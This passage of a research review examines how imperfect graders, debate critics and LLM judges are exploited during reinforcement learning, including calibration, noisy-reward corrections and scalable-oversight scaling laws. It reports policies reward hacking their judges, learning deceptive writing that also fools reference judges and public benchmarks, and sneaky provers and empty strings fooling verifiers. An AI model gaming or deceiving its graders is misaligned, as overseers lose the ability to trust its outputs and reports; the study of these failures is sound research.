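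The Google DeepMind runs are better evidence that debate can delay reward hacking, because they include repeats and problems that the policy still had to learn to solve. However, they show this delay only for critics under a tight word limit. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) similarly calls debate a promising way to train models, but describes preventing judge exploitation as an open challenge.

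### Does the critic need training?

The Google DeepMind researchers found no benefit from a frozen critic. In the debates optimised by choosing among samples, however, an untrained critic improved the selected answers, and selecting its most damaging critiques made no detectable difference. The results therefore appear to conflict on whether the critic needs to be trained.

Part of the explanation may be that sampling leaves the proposer unchanged, so it can't learn which errors the critic and judge both miss. A proposer that trains for long enough against a frozen critic and a frozen judge can learn this, because the two together amount to one larger frozen grader. A critic that keeps training can adapt as the proposer's mistakes change.

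The critic's starting ability may also matter. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that an untrained critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones. The Google DeepMind policy started out slightly worse than the judge at solving the problems, so it might not have met this condition as an untrained critic. The debaters in the sampling experiment were mostly much stronger than their judges. That experiment also averaged scores over 50 critiques, which made them less noisy than the rewards in a training run.

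*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that trained critics do better than fixed ones, but in a game that doesn't reward persuasion. A generator writes a short biography, a critic names one claim that is probably wrong, and an external checker compares it with Wikipedia. The critic earns a reward only if the checker confirms the error. For programming tasks, the critic proposes a test that the program might fail. On eight-sentence biographies, the trained generator scored 0.889 for factual accuracy, compared with 0.867 for a method that checks every fact, and it needed about 77,000 checks instead of 439,000.

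In that game, a critic can improve its reward only by getting better at finding real errors. A critic facing a language-model judge can also improve its reward by becoming more persuasive, so training the critic may help or harm the proposer. Wu and colleagues' results therefore support training critics when their objections can be checked reliably, but are weaker evidence about debates in which the judge has only the players' statements to rely on.

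There is little direct evidence about frozen judges. Kenton and colleagues base their conclusion on preliminary runs, which they describe in one sentence. The MATS researchers list a comparison with a fixed critic among the controls they had not yet run. A cleaner test would start two runs from the same policy, with the same judge, word limit and learning rate, and update the critic in only one.

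## Measuring, calibrating and correcting a grader

A developer needs questions with known answers to find out whether a judge is getting worse during training. A few hundred are enough to measure how often the judge is right and whether its stated probabilities are reliable, but correcting the judge is harder.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely a judge's stated probabilities match how often answers are correct. If a well-calibrated judge gives many answers a 70% chance of being correct, about 70% of them are. Discrimination is how well the judge separates correct answers from wrong ones, and Youden's J is one measure of it.

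Suppose that a judge grades ten answers, five of them correct. It gives five answers a score of 0.9, and four of these are correct. It gives the other five a score of 0.4, and one of these is correct. The Brier score is the average squared distance between the score and the truth, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

(4 × 0.1² + 0.9² + 0.6² + 4 × 0.4²) / 10 = 0.185

To find the expected calibration error, the developer groups answers with similar scores, takes the gap between each group's average score and its share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

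(5 × |0.9 − 0.8| + 5 × |0.4 − 0.2|) / 10 = 0.15

Lower is better for both measures. If the developer accepts every answer that scores above 0.5, J is 4/5 − 1/5, or 0.6. Three other judges could grade the same ten answers like this:

| Judge | Brier score | Calibration error | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, scores of 0.9 and 0.4 | 0.185 | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| Original, rescaled to 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.160 | 0 | 0.6 |
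| Gives every answer 0.5 | 0.250 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives correct answers 0.55 and wrong ones 0.45 | 0.203 | 0.45 | 1 |

The judge that gives every answer 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but useless as a source of reward. The timid judge in the last row has the worst calibration error, but it would be the best of the four to train against because it always scores a correct answer above a wrong one. The Brier score combines calibration with this ability to discriminate, and it ranks the timid judge below the rescaled one. A developer choosing a grader for training should therefore look at discrimination first.

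### Fitting a judge to human verdicts

Arnesen, Rein and Michael wanted a calibrated judge for their debates about short stories because they used its confidence as the reward. GPT-4 Turbo was unsuitable at first. When they asked it for a probability, its answers were overconfident and clustered near the extremes. It also sided with a one-sided adviser 72% of the time, although the adviser argued for the correct answer in only half the cases. It must therefore have agreed with the adviser in at least 44% of the cases where the adviser was wrong.

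Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned the judge on human verdicts from two earlier studies, which covered both debates and one-sided advice. They then took the judge's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the tokens naming each debater, rather than from the number it wrote. If the judge assigned 0.7 to the first debater's name and 0.3 to the second's, its confidence in the first debater was 0.7. On held-out transcripts, the fine-tuned judge was more accurate and better calibrated than the original.

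The judge's fit depended on who had written the transcripts. It was fitted to human verdicts on advisers who were people or GPT-4 models, but the new adviser was a much smaller Llama model. Before the adviser was trained to persuade, the judge sided with it only 36% of the time, though the adviser was right in half the cases. After training, the judge sided with it about half the time, which matched how often the adviser was right, but the judge was no more accurate than before.

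Arnesen and colleagues also tried a remedy that needs no labels. They had the judge separately read a one-sided case for each of the two answers, then combined the two verdicts. A judge that trusts every adviser too much overrates both answers, so the bias largely cancels. Accuracy was 72%, compared with 68% when the judge read a single case.

### Rescaling leaves the ranking alone

The usual way to recalibrate a judge is to fit a curve that maps each raw score to how often answers with that score are correct. The curve normally rises, so a higher raw score still gives a higher corrected score. If a judge scores the wrong answer, 78, at 0.9 and the correct answer, 77, at 0.8, the curve might lower these scores to 0.6 and 0.5, but best-of-N still selects 78. Rescaling can't correct a ranking error because the only information it uses about each answer is the raw score.

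Reinforcement learning is almost as insensitive to how rewards are scaled. GRPO normalises the rewards within each group, so adding a constant to every reward or multiplying them all by a positive number changes nothing. Any order-preserving rescaling of yes-or-no rewards is a combination of these two operations.

A curved rescaling can change which answer gets the higher reward when the reward is an average over several gradings. Suppose one answer always scores 0.5, and another scores 0.9 half the time and 0.2 the other half. The second answer has the higher average score, 0.55, but the lower average logarithm. In experiments by Arnesen and colleagues, debaters trained on the logarithm of the judge's confidence won 41% of debates against debaters trained on the confidence itself, and those trained on the log-odds won 42%. The choice of scale somewhat affected how well the debaters learned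 to win, but it gave the judge no new information about who was right.

Calibration is more useful when a decision depends on the score itself, such as when to stop sampling or which answers to send to a person. In *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) had a small model write several solutions at once and stopped it when any answer's estimated chance of being correct passed a threshold. Their verifier matched the best accuracy of other verifiers in less than half the time. It also raised best-of-64 accuracy by up to 6%, but that gain came from reading all the candidate solutions together, which gave the verifier new evidence and changed its ranking.

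Kim and colleagues also checked calibration on the answers that best-of-64 selected. This is a harder test than checking it on all answers, since the highest of 64 scores is more likely than most to be an overestimate. On competition mathematics problems, the scores of the selected answers remained well calibrated. But the model writing the solutions did not train against the verifier, so it had no chance to learn what the verifier overrated.

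### Calibration against a policy that changes

A judge can lose its calibration without changing. Suppose it gives 1,000 answers a score of 0.9 and 900 of them are correct, so it is perfectly calibrated at that score. The 100 wrong answers all end with an invented check of the result. On a hard question, where the policy's ordinary attempts average 0.3, adding an invented check raises the reward to 0.9, so training favours the habit. If the policy eventually answers every question this way and gets them all wrong, the judge still gives each answer 0.9, and its calibration error has risen from 0 to 0.9.

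Recalibrating during training would not solve this. If half of the answers that score 0.9 are wrong midway through training, the new curve would convert 0.9 to 0.5 for all of them, and a sound solution would lose as much reward as one with an invented check. The developer needs a grader that scores the sound solution higher.

Real graders' error rates depend on what they grade. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader that had no reference answers and rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems, but 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter. A developer who calibrated it on easy problems would badly underestimate how often it rejects correct answers to hard ones. They also cite a training run in which a weak judge scored medical answers against a list of criteria. Of the criteria the judge newly counted as met, the share it was wrong about rose from 39% to 65% during training.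 There was no such trend with a strong judge.

### Correcting rewards for estimated error rates

If a developer knows a grader's error rates, it seems natural to adjust the rewards for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive two ways to do so for a grader whose errors are random. Their backward correction replaces each reward of 1 or 0 with:

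corrected reward = (reward − f) / (τ − f)

With τ = 0.9 and f = 0.10, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.125 and a rejected one gets −0.125. The grader accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, so correct answers average exactly 1 and wrong answers average exactly 0, as they would with a perfect grader. However, the rewards are noisier when the grader is poor. If τ is 0.5 and f is 0.4, an accepted answer gets 6 and a rejected one gets −4.

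The forward correction avoids the division and needs only the false negative rate, which is 0.1 in the same example. It multiplies the gradient of an accepted answer by 0.1 and that of a rejected answer by −0.9. These weights average zero for correct answers, so training doesn't directly change their probability. For wrong answers they average −0.8, or −J, so training makes wrong answers less likely, which makes correct ones more likely.

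To estimate the false negative rate during training, Cai and colleagues have a small language model recheck a random tenth of the rejected answers. For example, if a rule-based checker accepts 270 answers and rejects 730, and the second model overturns 3 of the 73 rejections it rechecks, the estimate is that the checker wrongly rejected about 30 answers in total, a false negative rate of 30/(270 + 30), or 10%. This assumes that the checker never accepts a wrong answer and that the second model's reversals are correct.

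Using this estimate with the forward correction raised four models' average accuracy on six mathematics tests by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the uncorrected checker. Merely restoring the reward for answers that the second model approved did not reliably help. For all four models, rewarding the policy directly with a language model's verdicts was worse than using the checker, and it left a small Llama model at 8.7%, below its starting accuracy of 12.6%.

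It is not obvious why the correction helps. The theory of Youden's J implies that random errors already leave the direction of training unchanged on average, and both corrections only rescale or shift the rewards. GRPO's normalisation would cancel the corrections, so Cai and colleagues bypass it. They acknowledge that the constant in the forward correction does not affect the expected gradient, and that it acts through practical details such as small batches and limits on the size of each update. Some of the gain could therefore come from removing the normalisation rather than from the correction, and the comparison does not separate the two effects.

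### Why the correction fails on systematic errors

Both corrections assume that a grader's error rates are the same for every answer. The earlier grader, for example, makes random errors but always accepts a lone colon. Before the backward correction, a colon earns 1 and a correct answer averages 0.9. After it, a colon earns 1.125 and a correct answer averages 1. The colon still scores higher because the correction only rescales the rewards, which can't change the top-ranked answer.

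Cai and colleagues state the problem in general terms. Among answers that are all correct, or all wrong, the expected update is:

average weight × average gradient + covariance of weight and gradient

The corrections set the average weight to the right value but do not remove the covariance. The covariance is zero if the grader's errors are random. If the grader accepts wrong answers more often when they are written in a certain style, the covariance is positive in the direction of that style.

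Their own test with patterned errors was nevertheless encouraging. They added false negatives at a rate of 45% for some answer formats and 5% for others, and false positives at a rate of 20% for all formats. Uncorrected training lowered a small Qwen model's average accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%, while training with the forward correction raised it to 31.9%. But these systematic errors were fairly harmless, because no format or phrase guaranteed a reward for a wrong answer. The decline without correction is also surprising, since J was positive for every format and theory predicts slow progress in that case.

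Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested the forward correction on errors that favour particular wrong answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with answer keys that contained a model's own mistakes. When half the keys were wrong, neither the forward correction nor four other algorithmic improvements clearly beat plain GRPO, and all scored more than three points lower on MATH-500 than training with correct keys. According to Gupta and Joshi, the correction failed even when it used the true error rates. On a question with a wrong key, the grader rejects every correct answer and accepts the mistake the policy is most inclined to make. An error rate averaged over the dataset does not identify these questions.

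Repairing the answer keys helped. Zhu and Kang reviewed 600 examples from a widely used dataset for translating questions into database queries and corrected errors in 372. Five models trained on the original examples were 5% to 12% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones. The work was slow because one researcher proposed each correction and another checked it, and it required people who could recognise the right answer.

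### When the labels come from people

People who check an AI system's work often know that it is usually right, and this knowledge influences their verdicts. Recchia and colleagues measured the effect with 192 online participants, who each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. Participants first recorded a guess, then questioned a GPT-3.5 model that had answered three of their four questions correctly, then gave a final answer.

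Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but always accepting the model's answers would have given 75%. Participants moved towards the model's answer even when it was wrong. The average shift would have taken someone who began undecided to about 82% confidence in the model's answer when it was right and about 69% when it was wrong.

These results give approximate error rates for a human grader. Each participant saw one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 answered it correctly, so people accepted roughly 62% of the model's wrong answers. The overall accuracy of 71% implies that they accepted about 82% of its right answers, so their J was only about 0.2. A participant who accepted every answer would have been more accurate, at 75%, but would have had a J of zero, and those verdicts would be worthless for training.

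Half of the participants also read arguments for both answers before questioning the model. They deferred to it less and did better on the questions it got wrong, but their overall accuracy was not significantly higher, and their Brier scores were worse than the other group's. Recchia and colleagues explain that confidently deferring to a model that is right three times in four earns a good Brier score. A developer who picked human graders by their Brier scores could therefore end up with the most deferential ones.

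In a larger experiment by Recchia and colleagues, more time and better tools did not make people more accurate than the model they were checking. 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions, using GPT-4's answers and about 20 minutes of online research per question. Half of them also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. Average accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it, while GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time. After their research, people in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong.

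A judge trained on such verdicts would learn to approve wrong answers that people find credible, and the policy could then learn to produce them. Recording a guess first did not protect participants in the first experiment because they could change it, which the judge in Zhou's commit-first procedure cannot do. The verdicts that Arnesen and colleagues used may be less affected, since the advisers in those transcripts were right only half the time, giving people less reason to defer. Recchia and colleagues caution that they tested only simple forms of help and that their results provide little evidence about more elaborate methods of oversight.

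### Verifiers retrained between rounds

A developer who has correct answers for many questions can use them to keep retraining the grader. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this at OpenAI with grade-school mathematics. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller verifier scored them. Each round had two stages:

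1. **Train the verifier.** Starting from the same untrained model each time, the verifier learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones. Its examples come from the provers of all earlier rounds, and the answer key supplies the truth.
2. **Train the prover.** The prover plays two roles. As a "helpful" prover, it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. As a "sneaky" prover, it earns reward for wrong ones that do.

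The sneaky prover finds the verifier's exploitable errors, and the next verifier learns from them. To test the verifiers, Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers only to fool them, using three kinds of reward. Over the rounds, these attacks took more and more steps to succeed. After the first round, none succeeded within 8,000 steps against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's training compute. Verifiers with a thousandth remained vulnerable to two of the attacks until the fourth retraining.

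The game also kept the solutions readable. A prover trained only on the answer key became highly accurate, but its solutions grew long and largely unintelligible, and people given 45 seconds to check each one made more mistakes. People could check the helpful prover's solutions as well as the untrained model's. The helpful prover was much more accurate than the untrained model but less accurate than the prover trained only on the key, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids this loss by leaving the solver unchanged and training a separate model to rewrite its solutions to make them easier to check. The evidence that the rewritten solutions are easier to follow does not yet include large tests with people.

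The prover–verifier game failed when the verifier was as large as the prover. The verifier did not become more robust, and the prover was accurate but its solutions were hard to check. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, though they could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause. This is discouraging for self-play, where the judge and the policy are often the same model.

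Gupta and Joshi cite a more recent experiment that retrained a judge only once, on strings known to fool it. When a policy was then trained with the retrained judge, the average number of wrong answers the judge accepted fell from 655 to 42, and all eight collapses seen with the original judge disappeared. But a further search found new strings that fooled the retrained judges between 9% and 31% of the time. The retraining had fixed the weaknesses the policy was exploiting, but with longer or stronger training the policy might have found others.

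### Updating the judge and the policy together

Without an answer key, a developer might still update the judge on the policy's latest outputs so that it keeps up. Sarr (2026), in *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play*, tested this in a world of only 4,096 possible outputs, each with a known quality. Sarr could therefore calculate the policy's true average quality exactly, as well as how closely the judge's ranking of all the outputs agreed with the true one. The policy and judge were small neural networks, and the judge began partly accurate. The averages at the end of training were:

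| How Sarr updated the judge | True quality | Agreement with true ranking |
|---|---|---|
| After every policy update | 1.59 | 0.45 |
| Never | 1.61 | 0.72 |
| After every ten policy updates | 1.91 | 0.67 |
| After every ten, with a small set of true scores | 1.98 | 0.72 |
| With continual access to the truth | 2.21 | 0.99 |

When Sarr updated the judge after every step, the policy improved once and then almost stopped, while the judge's scores for the policy's outputs kept rising. The policy had narrowed to a few outputs, and the judge was adapting to those. Updating after every step did no better than leaving the judge frozen. Updating less often worked better, even though the resulting judge agreed with the truth slightly less than the frozen one did. Sarr suggests this was because the policy had more time to explore before it narrowed.

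The experiment involved no language and only five runs per setting, and one bad run lowered the first method's average. The differences between the methods that lacked true scores may therefore not carry over to language models. The benefit of true scores is easier to explain. Kirchner and colleagues also relied on them throughout, and in the experiments with planted errors, even occasional use of a correct checker kept some policies improving.

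### What to measure and report

Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting a grader's false positive and false negative rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. Rates measured on a standard test set describe answers that the policy may no longer write. They also recommend reporting true accuracy alongside the training reward for the best and final versions of the policy. In Zhou's self-play experiment, for example, someone who saw only the judge's rising acceptance rate would have thought the training had succeeded.

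Measuring the two error rates requires separate samples of correct and wrong answers. If a researcher checks 100 wrong answers and the grader accepts 10, the 95% margin of error is about six percentage points. If it accepts none, the true acceptance rate could still be as high as 3%, a calculation that Zhu and Kang use for their label checker. If a policy is right 95% of the time, finding 100 wrong answers requires about 2,000 answers whose correctness is known. Gupta and Joshi also recommend deliberately trying to fool the grader, which can uncover errors too rare to appear in such samples.

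They also ask for the grader's exact version and settings, because small changes in how a program extracts answers can shift scores by up to 10 points. Their other recommendations include repeated runs, more than one family of models, and comparison runs with random rewards or rewards for format alone. These comparisons would show how much of a gain is unrelated to the grader's verdicts, a particular concern with Qwen models.

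When few answers are known to be right or wrong, a second judge can help reveal whether a policy is exploiting the first. Arnesen and colleagues had an untrained GPT-4o judge the same models as their fitted judge. The models' win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 for the debaters but only 0.51 for the one-sided advisers, which suggests that the advisers had learned to appeal to one particular judge. Agreement between judges is weaker evidence that a policy isn't exploiting its judge, since Zhou's policy fooled judges it had never trained against.

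The check against the truth also has to be separate from training decisions. If a developer saves 50 versions of a policy and keeps the one that scores highest on a set of known answers, that score is probably too high, for the same reason that the best of 50 samples tends to be overrated. A separate set of answers, used only after the choice is final, gives a fair estimate.

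## When the grader is itself a capable model

Correcting a judge requires answers that people know to be right or wrong, and these are expensive, so developers can more easily replace a weak judge with a stronger one. When debaters were trained with reinforcement learning, the stronger of the two MATS judges still lost accuracy, but more slowly. Experiments without a critic show more clearly how much a stronger judge helps.

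### How far a stronger grader raises the ceiling

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write short Python programs. Normally a computer runs each program on three tests. In two of their runs, a language model instead read the program and predicted which tests it would pass. They then scored the policies on new problems with the real tests:

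| Grader during training | Best score | Step of best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 0.487 | | |
| 4-billion-parameter model | 0.704 | 39 | 0.652 |
| 30-billion-parameter model | 0.871 | 179 | 0.869 |
| Real tests | 0.900 | 209 on average | 0.884 |

At its best, the policy with the small grader achieved just over half of the improvement that the real tests produced, and the policy with the large grader achieved 93% of it. With the small grader, the score peaked early and then fell while the grader's rewards kept rising.

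Each language model graded only one run, so the exact figures may be partly due to chance. It is also unclear which of the small grader's weaknesses caused the harm. Both graders recognised over 90% of the tests that their policy's programs passed, but the small one had lower precision, meaning that more of its predicted passes were failures. But precision depends partly on the policy. A grader that recognises 90% of passes and mistakes 20% of failures for passes has a precision of 95% if the programs pass four tests in five, but 82% if they pass only half. Plesner and colleagues point out that separating the grader's quality from the policy's would require giving both graders the same programs.

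Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, did give many judges the same material, 2,000 answers of which exactly half were correct. The judges first saw the reference answer, then worked without it:

| Judge | Accuracy with the reference answer | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61% | 55% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92% | 74% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96% | 79% |
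| Qwen3-235B | 94% | 80% |

The Qwen judges gain most of the benefit of size by 4 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter judge with the reference answer is far more accurate than a 235-billion-parameter judge without it. Yan and colleagues trained a small policy on mathematics with five graders and found that the more accurate graders produced larger gains. They also warn that the weakest grader may make a policy worse.

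Size helped less on difficult cases. In a second test, on 1,000 answers that had split five strong judges three to two, Qwen3-4B classified 72.4% correctly and Qwen3-32B 71.8%. Most of these answers were wrong, which Yan and colleagues attribute to larger models' tendency to accept wrong answers. But the selection exaggerates the effect, because Qwen3-32B was one of the five judges. At most three of them can be right about each answer, so their average score could hardly exceed 60%. The model gpt-oss-120b, which was not one of the five, scored 87.9%.

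Large graders can also make exploitable errors. Gupta and Joshi cite tests in which responses with no content, such as a single symbol, fooled a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge 81% of the time on average and GPT-4o 15% of the time.

### Weak and strong judges with a rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini as a weak rubric judge or gpt-oss-120b as a strong one. A panel of three stronger models, not used in training, served as a reference.

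Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and measured the share of these credits that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose on medical questions (the run that Gupta and Joshi cite) and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its improvement, while the policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

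The strong judge gave about one-seventh as many wrong credits as the weaker one, but its errors were of the same kinds and in nearly the same proportions. If a criterion asks for a drug's maximum dose and a warning about liver damage, for example, either judge might credit an answer that includes only one of the two, merely implies the warning, or discusses the drug's safety in general. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the weaknesses come from rubric grading itself rather than from a particular model.

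A judge that is good at one task may be poor at another. Qwen3-30B-A3B was the successful 30-billion-parameter grader in the programming experiment, but it was the worst of the five candidates that Mahmoud and colleagues considered as rubric judges. On medical questions, 37% of its verdicts gave credit that the panel's majority rejected, compared with 5% for the smaller gpt-oss-20b.

### Similar test scores, different policies

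Choosing a grader by its accuracy on a fixed test can go badly wrong, although the VerifyBench results suggest that this approach works. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes a fine-tuned mathematics verifier that scored well on such a test. After about 450 training iterations, the rewards it gave rose far above those of GPT-4o, the reference, and training eventually collapsed. Training with the verifier from before fine-tuning did not have this problem.

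Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied the question in more detail at Meta. Their experiment had four stages:

1. A "gold-standard" judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored answers to a wide range of requests from 0 to 9.
2. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to reproduce these scores. Some gave a score immediately. Others reasoned first, and most of these had also learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning.
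3. Three policies, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, each trained on the scores of one small judge at a time.
4. The gold judge scored the trained policies' answers to 1,000 new requests.

The table shows how closely the small judges agreed with the gold judge before policy training, alongside what happened to the policies. Agreement is scaled so that 100 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

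| Small judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold judge's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Ended low |
| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics | 89.7 | Ended low |
| 8B, reasoning learned from scores alone | 86.0 | Stayed low |
| 4B, imitated the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, imitated the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The 14-billion-parameter judge agreed with the gold judge more often than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, yet every policy trained on it ended up severely reward hacking. Larger judges without reasoning delayed the hacking and allowed a higher peak, but did not prevent it. KL penalties of four strengths did not prevent it either. With rubrics written by the gold judge, the 14-billion-parameter judge had the best agreement in the table, but policies trained on it still hacked it.

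Policies also did better with judges that reasoned more. They did worst when the judge reasoned for an average of 43 tokens, better at 200, and best at 982.

The agreement scores measured the judges on ordinary answers, which other models had written before the policies began training. The policies later found unusual answers. There is a similar gap in the theory of best-of-N, where a grader's average performance barely constrains how well it judges the answers it scores highest.

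### When the stand-in for the truth is fooled too

Liu and colleagues read roughly 100 answers from a Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. They found that the policy had learned a way of writing that deceived the judge, which it used in every answer they read, and that it had not become more helpful. Judged only by the gold judge's final scores, the experiment would have been a clear success for reasoning judges. But those scores had risen oddly, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then very fast.

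The same writing deceived the gold judge, even after Liu and colleagues rewrote its instructions to warn against it. It also worked on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with a baseline model's. This policy, an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024, beat the baseline about 90% of the time in creative writing, which placed it above Gemini 2.5 and just below OpenAI's o3. The policies that started from Qwen models scored lower on the benchmark.

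Liu and colleagues conclude that a reasoning judge needs access to the gold judge's reasoning to be effective. One plausible explanation is that a small judge trained to imitate this reasoning also picks up the gold judge's weaknesses, so a policy that learns to fool the small judge can also fool the gold judge. A small judge without this training has more weaknesses that the gold judge doesn't share, so the gold judge's scores reveal when a policy exploits them. If so, both kinds of policy exploited their judges, but the gold judge could detect only one kind. GPT-4.1 had no part in the training, so at least some of the weaknesses must be common to several models.

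This affects how to read any study that uses a model in place of the truth, including Gao and colleagues' study, which used a gold reward model. A fall in the reference judge's scores is a sign of hacking, but a rise may only mean that the policy is fooling both judges. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), for example, defines reward hacking partly by a large gap between the training judge's scores and those of a stronger judge from another model family. It states that the stronger judge is not ground truth. That caution is needed because Liu and colleagues' most deceptive policies would have shown only a small gap between the training judge's scores and those of the study's own gold judge. Answer keys, such as those in the Google DeepMind debates and Zhou's self-play experiment, do not have this weakness.

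Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning signal that needs no second judge. They show the policy the rubric, have it write answers, and then measure the probability it assigns to the same answers without the rubric. The less the rubric changes these probabilities, the more the policy has learned to follow it unprompted. In all four main runs, this signal peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score, whereas the weak judges' scores kept rising to the end. A developer could use the signal to decide when to stop training, but Mahmoud and colleagues validated it against a panel of models, so it may miss whatever the panel misses.

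### The gap between the grader and the policy

A judge's ability to catch mistakes depends on which model made them. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models solve problems and judge one another's solutions without reference answers. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B's false positive rate rose from 0.32 on solutions by Llama-3.1-8B to 0.83 on those by Qwen3-32B, the increase that Gupta and Joshi cite. The comparison used problems on which every model had made at least one mistake, so the stronger model's errors did not simply come from harder problems.

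Weaker models often contradict themselves or make other obvious mistakes. A stronger model is more likely to overlook a case early and then reason consistently from there, which produces a tidy solution with a wrong answer. If the judge accepts 95% of correct solutions from both models, its J is 0.63 for the weaker model and 0.12 for the stronger one.

During training, a policy may move from the first situation towards the second. As it got better at mathematics, its remaining errors would then become harder to catch, even if it never learned to exploit the judge. However, these figures compare different models, and Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has directly measured how much this effect increases exploitable errors during training.

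A stronger judge may not solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as filters for other models' solutions. GPT-4o's advantage shrank as the solver became stronger, and with strong solvers neither filter raised accuracy by more than about 10 points. Judges with more mathematical ability were clearly better on problems of medium difficulty. On hard problems, the average of their accuracy on correct and wrong solutions levelled off at around 65%.

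Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, model the gap with Elo ratings, the system chess players use. If the overseer has rating G in a particular game and the system it oversees has rating H, the overseer wins with probability:

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Engels and colleagues rated each model separately as a judge and as a debater, then compared these ratings with its general ability, measured by people's votes on the website Chatbot Arena. In debate, the overseer is the judge, and it wins by choosing the correct side. An overseer has a 50% chance of winning when its rating equals its opponent's, and a 9% chance when its rating is 400 points lower.

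On questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters were no harder to judge. Engels and colleagues expected the second result because debate is adversarial. A better liar presumably also faces a better opponent. When solutions were unopposed, stronger models' errors were harder to catch, which suggests that an opponent can offset part of the gap between debater and judge. But these debaters were prompted to argue assigned sides. Training them might well change the result, since trained critics have learned to mislead judges.

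When the debaters are 400 points above the judge in general ability, the model predicts that oversight by debate succeeds only 51.7% of the time, compared with 50% for a judge that picks a side at random.

### Nine judges, about two votes

If one strong judge is not enough, a developer might combine several. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven companies on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It used the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct answer.

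Kohli measured how often the judges made mistakes on the same questions, and converted this into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the judges always err together. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

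A majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single judge. If the judges had made errors independently at the same individual rates, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the questions, and when they all agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Giving the more accurate judges more weight barely helped. On two other sets of questions, the best single judge was more accurate than the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points.

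Choosing more varied judges may help, but only to a limited extent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate their shared errors.

Both studies used fixed sets of answers, so these figures probably overstate how much a panel protects a training run. A policy trained against a panel can learn to exploit the errors its members share, as the policy in Zhou's self-play experiment did.

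### The previous generation as judge

The evidence on skill gaps is another reason for developers to let a trusted current model judge its successor, as the Google DeepMind researchers expect them to. The current model is usually the most capable judge whose behaviour the developer already knows, so using it keeps the skill gap small.

Engels and colleagues study chains of this kind, in which each model oversees a slightly more capable one, which then becomes the next overseer. The whole chain succeeds only if every step does. Suppose that an overseer has a 400-point advantage in the game over a system of equal general ability, that both sides' ratings rise point for point with general ability, and that the final system is 400 points more capable than the first overseer. The formula then gives:

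| Steps | Chance of success at each step | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% |
| 3 | 82% | 56% |

A chain of two steps is best here. If the overseer has no advantage at equal ability, the chance of success falls from 9% with one step to 6% with two. The 51.7% figure for debate is already based on the best number of steps.

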